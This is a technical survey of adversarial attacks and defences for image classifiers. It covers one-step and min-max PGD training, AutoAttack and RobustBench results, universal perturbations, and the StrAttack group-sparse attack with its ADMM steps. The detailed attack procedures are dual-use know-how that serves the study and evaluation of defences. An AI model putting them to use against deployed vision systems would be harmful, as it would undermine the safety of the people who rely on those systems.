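Here y_LL is the least likely class. A network trained and tested this way correctly classified 77.3% of unaltered images and 73.4% of images attacked at 8/255, so accuracy was lower under attack, as expected. The effect also disappears with attacks that take many steps, presumably because their output is more varied.

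### Why one step is not enough

One-step training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks, even without leaked labels. The trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network, when the attack took many small steps towards the least likely class with a budget of 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but saw no benefit and suspected that they needed much larger networks.

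*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained the failure. Training lowers the loss at whatever point the attack finds, and one-step training equally rewards two ways of doing this. The network can classify every nearby image correctly, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each training image that one gradient step lands on a harmless point.

Their measurements on ImageNet networks point to the second. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so this gradient masking comes from gradients that point the wrong way rather than from gradients close to zero, as in distilled networks.

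An attacker can avoid the bend by taking a small random step before calculating the gradient. With a total budget of 16/256, this raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so near the original image, a random step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

### Retraining on a stored batch

The simplest form of adversarial training is to attack a trained network once, add the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels, and train again. This takes little compute and can use attacks that are too slow to run at every training step. But the added images were made to fool the network with its original weights, and retraining changes those weights.

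A linear classifier might take two pixels as input, with weights of 2 and −1 and a correct label of +1. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which reduces the score by 0.3. If retraining on this perturbation changes the weights to 1.5 and 1.5, the stored perturbation no longer has any effect because its two changes cancel. The classifier would then appear fully protected in a test that used only the stored examples, but lowering both pixels by 0.1 would still reduce its score by 0.3, as much as the original perturbation did before retraining.

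Real networks have far more weights, and retraining may give some wider benefit, but the procedure does not search for the new network's weak points. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this problem by continually updating their examples to match the current version of the network. With a stored batch, test results depend heavily on whether the attacker reuses old examples or creates new ones against the retrained network.

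### Borrowing examples from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training also uses examples from fixed networks, but it draws on several of them and mixes in examples from the network in training. Tramèr and colleagues chose one of these networks at random for each batch and replaced half the images with one-step examples from it. A defender can calculate the fixed networks' gradients in advance. The network in training can't influence the examples from the fixed networks, so it can't lower its loss by making them weaker.

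The table gives error rates in percent for Inception v3 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column is the worst result over 20 attacks that Tramèr and colleagues transferred from networks they had kept out of training.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack with full access | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| One-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
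| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

One-step training again looks better against a fully informed attacker than against one who has to transfer examples. Ensemble training reduces the error from transferred attacks, as intended, but does not help against stronger attackers with full access. Tramèr and colleagues report that its error rates under iterative attacks and under the attack with a random first step are similar to those of the one-step network, or roughly 65% for the random-step attack.

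In a 2017 competition in which entrants attacked each other's defences, mostly by transfer, an ensemble-trained network came first of 70 entries in the first development round. Other teams built on the network after its release. One team's version, which added random changes to each image, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted, while the overall winner, which relied on removing noise from images, fell to 11.8% against some attacks. These results support ensemble training as a defence against transfer. It was not designed to stop attacks that use the defended network's own weights and take many steps.

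### Min-max training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a defence within a budget should achieve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and the average runs over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep even that damage small. One-step training fits the same formula, with a single gradient step as a rough guess at the maximum.

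Their better guess comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. For every batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. Start each image at a random point within ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
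4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep it in the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the network's weights using the loss on the final images and their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in seven steps of 2. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and its random start is 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 108, the maximum allowed. If the sign later changes, the value moves back to 106. The attack can therefore follow a bend in the loss surface that a one-step attack would miss.

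If the true inner maximum of the loss is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image, whichever attack produced it. A weak attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum. If it finds a loss of 0.1 when the worst possible loss is 3, the image has little effect on training even though an effective perturbation remains.

PGD also gives only a lower bound, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much it was likely to miss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. The results are good evidence for this but not proof, because an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist.

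The outer step raises a separate difficulty, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Under Danskin's theorem, if certain smoothness conditions hold, the gradient taken at the maximising perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed, still gives a direction that improves the worst case. Neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

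Network size also mattered. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class under min-max training. They failed because a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary, one that keeps a whole box around each training image on the correct side. The CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as the standard design it was based on.

### The results of 2017

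On MNIST, they trained and tested with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, with 40 attack steps of size 0.01 during training. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a fast-gradient-sign attack. The table shows accuracy in percent for the min-max networks.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
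| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, one run (40 steps for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2 | 45.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3 | – |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's logit loss | 94.0 | 46.8 |
| Worst attack transferred from a second copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

Attacks using the logit loss had broken defensive distillation, but they did no more damage to the adversarially trained network than attacks using the ordinary loss. Transferred attacks were also weaker than direct ones, as expected when a network's gradients are useful to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified more than half the attacked images, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "still far from satisfactory".

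The MNIST figure is much higher, but the dataset makes the task easy. Nearly every pixel is close to black or white. A change of 0.3 takes a black pixel to 0.3 and a white one to 0.7, and rounding each to the nearest extreme undoes the change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this rounding makes a network about as robust as min-max training does. The CIFAR-10 result better indicates how well the method works on photographs.

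Mądry and colleagues also tested attacks outside the conditions of training. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the l-infinity budget passed 0.3, the limit used in training. The same network kept fairly good accuracy under l2 perturbations of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse some human viewers. With an l2 budget of 4.5, an attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.16, which is within the trained l-infinity limit, or turn 20 pixels from black to white, which is far outside it. The l2 result may be too favourable, because it depends on PGD finding the worst cases. A later attack that uses no gradients found more l-infinity errors on the released MNIST network than improved versions of PGD did.

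### AutoAttack and the survival of min-max training

Later attacks defeated most defences from this period. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports successful attacks on seven of the nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted for 2018. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) names min-max training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

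Adversarial training has held up partly because it was built around the kind of attack that evaluators use. A defence that hides its gradients collapses when an attacker finds a way around this. Min-max training needs informative gradients to make its own training examples, so an improved attack usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, but not to zero. The original claim was also modest, with an accuracy below 50% on CIFAR-10 for a stated norm and perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them.

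PGD itself turned out to be an unreliable test of other people's defences. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to a badly chosen step size and to the ordinary training loss, whose gradient vanishes when the softmax saturates. Their replacement, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune for each defence:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and uses the ordinary loss,
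- the same method with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn,
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label,
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores.

The self-adjusting PGD starts with steps of twice the budget to search widely. At set iterations, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

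The new loss divides one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

With logits of 10, 6 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −4/10 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 20, as high-temperature distillation roughly does, gives −80/200, which is still −0.4. The rescaling that defeated early attacks on distilled networks therefore does not change this loss.

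AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences with random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The min-max networks lost little, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 (the released network differs slightly from the one in the 2017 table) and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST.

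Not every method called "adversarial training" is this stable. Feature-scattering adversarial training fell from 60.6% to 36.64% on CIFAR-10, and one of two networks from "bilateral" adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both then scored below the 2017 network they had appeared to improve on.

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks introduced in *RobustBench* (2020). The leaderboard's maintainers restrict the kinds of network they accept, because no fixed test can handle every way of obstructing an attack. They also welcome adaptive attacks, designed for one particular defence, and list the lowest robust accuracy found for each network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification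 and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

Adaptive attacks still lower some scores. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step inside a trained network, reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. An attack that replaced the filter with a smoother substitute when calculating gradients cut this to 73.10%, moving the network from first place to second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial examples made against the network it was based on.

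### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The attack therefore succeeds on about 21% of the images the network would otherwise get right. The 2017 min-max network ranks 79th, with 44.04% accuracy under attack. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

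Progress in the top scores has slowed. The best score was about 66% in late 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no leaderboard entries newer than 2024 and ranked MeanSparse first at 75.28%, its score from before the adaptive attack.

For ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at this budget in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 27.6%. Bunzel's average over 30 networks is 46.69%. Newer designs account for some of the gain. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) raised robustness by replacing the network's first stage, which usually cuts an image into patches, with a series of small convolutions. This helped against l-infinity attacks within the training budget, and even more against l1 and l2 attacks, which the training had not included.

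Robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared leaderboard networks with ordinarily trained ones. The last column below covers only networks with a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap to ordinary training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.92 |
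| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |

These gaps probably understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training in the leading CIFAR networks. Many of those networks trained on millions of extra synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have, and the same images might have improved the ordinary networks too. Bunzel also reports larger gaps, up to 29 points, compared with the best ordinary network of any design, but these partly reflect better architectures and more data.

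Adversarial training also takes more computing time than ordinary training. An attack step needs about as much work as an ordinary training step, one pass forward through the network and one back, so one-step training roughly doubles the work, and min-max training with seven attack steps multiplies it by about eight. Faster methods exist. A small network from *Fast is better than free*, a 2020 paper on one-step training with a random start, reaches 43.21% on the leaderboard, almost as much as the 2017 network. But the current leader needed a very large network and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

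Each of these percentages measures robustness only for a particular dataset, norm and budget. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% at the same 8/255 budget, with 100 classes instead of ten. The higher CIFAR-10 average in the l2 row reflects a weaker attacker, and those networks were trained for that norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) also tests ten of the l-infinity networks with l1 and l2 attacks, at several budgets each, to expose failures that testing with a single norm can miss. The leaderboard has no track for group-sparse perturbations. Changing one small block of pixels by 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 limit, so even a network that scored 100% within that limit could be vulnerable to such an attack.

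## One perturbation used on many images, from 2016

Most attacks calculate a new perturbation for every image, so the attacker needs each image, and some computing time, before the classifier sees it. An attacker can instead calculate one shared perturbation from sample images and add it to any later image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) mentions a semi-transparent sticker on a camera as one practical way to do this. The group in this attack is a set of images rather than a block of pixels. Classifiers trained with min-max adversarial training resist shared perturbations much better than perturbations of the same size calculated separately for each image. There appears to be no published test of defensive distillation against shared perturbations on an image classifier.

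### Building a shared perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a perturbation v of zero and go through a set of images one at a time:

1. Add v to the next image. If this changes the classifier's label, move on to the following image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change, in the l2 norm, that pushes the altered image across the decision boundary.
3. Add this extra change to v.
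4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest perturbation within the budget.

The algorithm repeats the pass until the perturbation v changes the classifier's label for a chosen share of the images. This usually takes several passes, because a change to v that works on one image can undo its effect on an earlier one.

The perturbations were built from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an l-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, and tested on 50,000 new images. The table gives fooling ratios in percent, first for the network each perturbation was built on and then for the five other networks.

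| Network used to build the perturbation | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 to 73.5 |

Transfer works best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even the worst pair has a fooling ratio of 39.2%. The attacker also needs little data. A perturbation built from 500 images, or one for every two classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

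These perturbations exist because the directions in which a small change most easily causes a misclassification are similar from image to image. A shared perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image, fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while a random one with the same norm fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then found the shortest path from each of many images to the decision boundary and compared the directions. Most lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 main directions of that space fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that were not used to find the space.

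The 2016 fooling ratios understate the danger because the search was slow and fairly weak. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) replaced that search with gradient steps that raise the average loss over a batch of images. They capped each image's loss so that one badly misclassified image couldn't dominate the average. With the same 5,000 images and ten passes, their method cut an Inception network's accuracy on new images to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for the older method, and took about a twentieth of the time.

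### Why a shared perturbation is the weaker attack

For any network and any budget ε, the following inequality holds:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

On the left, the attacker picks one δ for all n images, while on the right each image gets its own δᵢ. An attacker with separate perturbations does at least as well, because they can always set every δᵢ to the best shared δ.

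Suppose there are two images and only two allowed perturbations, A and B. A causes losses of 3 and 0 on the two images, and B causes losses of 0 and 2. The best single perturbation for both images is A, with an average loss of 1.5. Choosing the worst perturbation for each image separately gives an average of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The gap is large because the two images are vulnerable to different perturbations, and it would be zero if the same perturbation were the worst for both.

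The same argument works if L counts errors. If perturbations chosen separately for each image can make a network misclassify at most 55% of images, no shared perturbation within the same budget can exceed 55%. Robustness to separate perturbations therefore carries over to shared ones without further training.

The guarantee holds only for the same network, norm and budget. This matters on ImageNet, where min-max networks are usually trained for changes of up to 4/255, while shared attacks commonly use 10/255. The inequality also can't be used to rank two networks, because the one that withstands separate perturbations better may withstand shared ones worse. It applies to the worst possible perturbations, which an actual attack may not find.

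### Tests on adversarially trained networks

Shafahi and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Shared perturbation | Separate, one step | Separate, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| One-step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Min-max | 87.3 | 86.1 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
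| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 17.2 |

The min-max network's accuracy fell by about one percentage point under the shared perturbation and by more than 41 points under separate perturbations for each image. The network was never trained on shared perturbations, so its robustness to them is a by-product, and is much greater than the inequality guarantees.

In the row for one-step training, the shared perturbation did far more damage than the separate one-step perturbations, so the one-step attack cannot have found the worst change for each image. The 0% under PGD confirms this. A tester can use the inequality as a simple check. If a shared perturbation does more damage than a per-image attack at the same budget, the per-image attack is too weak to measure robustness.

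### Training on shared perturbations

The last row of that table comes from universal adversarial training, which minimises the left side of the inequality, whereas min-max training minimises the right. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single δ throughout training. For each batch, they update the weights on images with δ added, move δ one gradient-sign step to raise the batch's average loss, then bring δ back within the budget. Because δ carries over between batches, it doesn't have to be rebuilt each time, and training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version updates δ and the weights from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no time. Its accuracy under the shared attack on CIFAR-10 was 86.1%, compared with 91.8% for the full version.

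Universal training also works at the larger budgets that shared attacks use on ImageNet. With changes of up to 10/255, an ordinary AlexNet, a small early network, fell from 56.4% to 3.9% accuracy, while a universally trained one fell from 49.5% to 42.0%. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand perturbations of that size made separately for each image. Universal training protects less well than min-max training against these separate attacks. On CIFAR-10, the universally trained network kept 17.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.8% for the min-max network.

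Mummadi and colleagues let the trainer choose how many images share a perturbation. They split each training batch into heaps of s images and run PGD on each heap's average loss to find one perturbation for all s images. With s = 1, this is ordinary min-max training. Doubling s by merging pairs of heaps cannot raise the attacker's best average loss, because two separate heaps could always have used the merged heap's perturbation. The loss at every s stays above that of a universal perturbation, since the attacker needs to fool only the images in the heap. Each step takes as much computation as in ordinary min-max training.

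Robustness here is the smallest l-infinity size, on a scale of 0 to 255, at which one shared perturbation makes a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 75% of images. The table compares the undefended network with the trained networks closest to 90% accuracy.

| Images sharing a perturbation in training | Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Smallest shared perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
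| Undefended | – | 93.3 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 89.9 | 37.1 |
| 64 | 14 | 89.9 | 44.1 |

Ordinary min-max training again gives most of the benefit. The network trained with a budget of 4 also withstood shared perturbations almost ten times as large. The inequality does not predict this, so it is an experimental finding about these networks only. Training against shared perturbations adds a little more because they damage each image less, which lets the defender use a larger budget for the same loss of accuracy.

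The sizes are only upper bounds, and they vary a lot between similar networks. In one series of min-max networks with training budgets of 14, 18, 22 and 26, they were 61, 56, 93 and 64. A difference of 6 between two networks therefore means little by itself, but Mummadi and colleagues found that s = 64 had an advantage across the whole range of accuracies they compared. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, sharing each perturbation among 32 images raised the smallest perturbation from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

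The trade-off in training on shared perturbations is clearest in their experiment on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel of an image and the attacker tries to make it output a chosen false scene. The two networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images. Attacking the min-max network took separate perturbations of size 11 or a shared one of size 62.5. Attacking the network trained on shared perturbations took separate ones of size 5.9 or a shared one of size 111.7. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for one image can erase its edges and other details, whereas a shared one has to work on unknown images and can only add patterns. If so, training on shared perturbations teaches a network to ignore added patterns but not to cope with missing details.

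*Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other kinds of coordination between images, including perturbations that differ from image to image but change the same few pixels. Under a single shared perturbation, its method reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 75.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.8% and 74.5% for min-max training. Gains of less than one point suggest little was left to improve.

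### Repairing a finished network

Retraining on a stored set of shared perturbations is much less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 with a pool of ten perturbations and five extra passes over the training data. A newly calculated perturbation fooled the retrained VGG-F on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%.

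*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) compared several ways of repairing a network with at most 5% of its training data. The attacks were targeted, with one perturbation pushing all images towards the same wrong class. The first and last rows are averages over seven networks, and the three fine-tuning rows are averages over six. Figures are percentages, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

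| Repair | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 79.4 | – |
| PGD fine-tuning, untargeted | 29.5 | 45.5 | −16.8 |
| PGD fine-tuning, attacker's target known | 46.4 | 16.7 | −10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten stored shared perturbations | 47.6 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Democratic Training | 69.3 | 2.8 | −2 |

The poor results for PGD fine-tuning are consistent with the inequality. Brief fine-tuning on little data may also leave a network weak against perturbations made separately for each image, in which case it has no robustness to carry over to a shared perturbation. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, did far better, with 81.6% accuracy under attack and a loss of 11 points on unaltered images. The 81.6% figure probably comes from fewer networks, since an 11-point loss would bring the average accuracy of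 any six of the seven below 75%.

Democratic Training is based on the observation that a shared perturbation makes a few features dominate the network's deeper layers. It creates altered images with this property and trains the network to label them correctly. The repair also worked against a shared patch covering only 2% of the image, which combines both kinds of group attack, and cut the average success rate from 60.1% to 1.4%. But Sun and colleagues made the perturbations for the original networks and used the same ones to test the repaired networks. The 2016 experiment was a harder test because it made new perturbations for the retrained network.

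### What to expect from distilled networks

The closest published test of distillation is in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). It used three networks that turn a road image into a steering angle between −1 and 1, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the angle by more than 0.3. One of the shared attacks, which apply the same perturbation to many images, succeeded on at least 99.9% of images against every undefended network. Distillation reduced the success of two per-image attacks but did not stop the shared ones. Retraining on stored adversarial examples did not stop them either, and the same shared attack still succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of images.

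Deng and colleagues' results on a steering network are weak evidence about classifiers. A steering network has no softmax, and so no temperature to raise, so they had to replace the softened probabilities with the outputs of an inner layer. The attack also penalised large perturbations without setting a fixed limit on their size, so a success rate near 100% is weak evidence about robustness to perturbations within such a limit.

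Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every image, using a separate perturbation for each. This does not prove that a single perturbation would fool them on many images.

Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation mainly enlarges the logits is a better guide. Rescaling alone changes no labels, so any shared perturbation would fool exactly as many images as before. In practice, attacks on distilled networks needed somewhat larger perturbations when each image had its own, and may need larger shared ones too. An attack using the ordinary loss would probably stall, but the fixes that worked for separate perturbations, such as dividing the logits by T or transferring from an undistilled network, should also work for shared ones.

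## The group-sparse attack of 2018 and its test of both defences

A StrAttack attacker makes a separate perturbation for each image, rather than one shared across images, and coordinates the pixels within it. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of defended network. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks and against networks retrained on stored adversarial examples, but neither test limited the size of the perturbation. The third test set an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the same as in the training of the min-max network under attack, and StrAttack fooled that network on 10% of images. Attacks without group structure did about as well.

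### Dividing the perturbation into groups

If the sliding mask that marks out the groups is r pixels wide and moves S pixels at a time, an image of W by H pixels has this many groups:

((W − r)/S + 1) × ((H − r)/S + 1)

When S equals r, the groups do not overlap. Xu and colleagues used this setting for most of their tests, with larger blocks for larger images.

| Dataset | Image size | Block size | Groups | Values per group |
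|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 2 × 2 | 196 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 2 × 2 | 256 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 299 × 299, colour | 13 × 13 | 529 | 507 |

The group penalty g adds up the l2 length of the perturbation in each group:

g(δ) = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δₙ‖₂

Here δ₁ is the part of the perturbation that lies in the first group, and so on.

Penalising the length of the change to each group, rather than its squared length, leaves whole groups unchanged. Suppose changing a certain group lowers the attacker's loss by 1.5 per unit of length. If the penalty is 2 per unit of length, even a tiny change adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the group stays unchanged. If the penalty is the squared length, a change of length 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty and lowers the loss by 0.015, so the attacker does better by changing the group a little. The same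 is true of nearly every other group, which is why attacks that minimise only the l2 norm spread over most of the image.

Within a group that the attack already uses, spreading the change over several pixels is more effective than concentrating it in one. If four pixels affect the loss equally, changing each by 0.25 has twice the effect of changing one by 0.5, although both perturbations have a length of 0.5.

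### The full objective

StrAttack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ g(δ)

while every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1 and no value changes by more than ε.

The first term is a constant c times f, Carlini and Wagner's loss on logit differences. The second term keeps the whole perturbation small, and the third concentrates it in a few groups. Xu and colleagues recommend γ = 1 and τ = 2, with c at 0.5 for MNIST, 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for ImageNet.

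Without the group penalty and the limit ε, this is Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. If the second term is also replaced by a mixture of the l1 norm and the squared l2 norm, the result is the elastic-net attack (EAD), an earlier method that favours perturbations with a small l1 norm. StrAttack therefore takes an attack that already worked and adds a penalty that influences where the changes go.

The code that Xu, Liu and colleagues released as *StrAttack* sets ε to 0.5, a limit too loose to give a classifier any real protection. The paper's main MNIST tests probably used the same limit, because the largest single change there averages exactly 0.5 for the hardest target classes.

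### Splitting the problem into steps

Ordinary gradient methods handle this objective badly. The length of a group has no well-defined slope at zero, where most groups should end up, and a gradient step can easily violate the strict limits on pixel values. Xu and colleagues instead used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which dates from the 1970s. It makes several copies of the unknown perturbation, uses each copy to handle one part of the problem, and gradually forces the copies to match.

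StrAttack has four copies:

- δ keeps the perturbation small.
- w keeps it within the limits on pixel values.
- y keeps it group-sparse.
- z fools the network.

Each of the first three copies has a multiplier, which is a running total of its past differences from z. The multipliers are u for δ, s for w and v for y. A further setting, ρ, controls how strongly the method penalises disagreement between the copies. With the paper's values of ρ = 1 and γ = 1, one round goes as follows:

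1. Set δ to (z − u)/3.
2. Set w to z − s, then move any value outside the limits to the nearest permitted value. For example, if ε is 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 can change by anything from −0.5 to +0.1.
3. Calculate z − v, apply the group threshold explained below, and store the result as y.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss at x + z, and set z to (ηz + (δ + u) + (w + s) + (y + v) − ∇f) / (η + 3).
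5. Add δ − z to u, w − z to s, and y − z to v.

The step size shrinks as η increases. η starts at 5 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If all the copies and multipliers are zero and the loss has a slope of −0.8 at some pixel, the first round raises that pixel's value in z by 0.8/8 = 0.1. By round 100, η is 50, and the same slope contributes 0.8/53, or about 0.015.

The first three steps solve their parts of the problem exactly and can run in parallel. The fourth also has an exact formula, but only because it replaces the network's loss with a linear approximation around the current z, plus a term that discourages large moves. The loss itself is not linear, so StrAttack, like any other gradient-based attack, can still miss the best perturbation.

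Four members of the same team had already used ADMM for attacks without group structure in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). They split the problem into only two parts, one for the size of the perturbation and one for fooling the network. In their l2 attack, the second part took up to 1,000 gradient steps for each of nine values of c in each of ten rounds, or up to 90,000 steps in total. StrAttack needs only one gradient per round to update z, but it takes many more rounds. With its default settings, the released code runs 27,000 rounds and calculates two gradients in each, or 54,000 in total, so the saving is modest.

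### How the threshold removes a group

Step 3 treats each group as a unit. Let c_G be the part of z − v that lies in group G. The new value of that group in y is

y_G = max(0, 1 − (τ/ρ)/‖c_G‖₂) · c_G

With τ = 2 and ρ = 1, the threshold τ/ρ is 2. If the group has a norm of 1.6, the factor is max(0, 1 − 2/1.6) = 0, which sets every value in the group to zero. If it has a norm of 4, the factor is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, which halves every value.

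For example, with a threshold of 2, a group with values of 3.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 has a norm of 4, so its values are halved to 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. An attack with an l1 penalty would instead apply the threshold to each value separately, which would reduce the first to 1.6 and the others to 0. The group threshold keeps small changes when they are in the same group as a large one.

The values in this example are larger than any actual pixel change. A pixel can change by at most 1, so a perturbation in an MNIST group of four pixels has a norm of at most 2, and z alone can never push such a group over the threshold. The multiplier makes it possible to cross the threshold because it accumulates the difference between y and z from round to round. The table follows one group and assumes for simplicity that its norm in z is 0.3 in every round.

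| Round | Norm of z − v | Norm of the group in y | Norm of the multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
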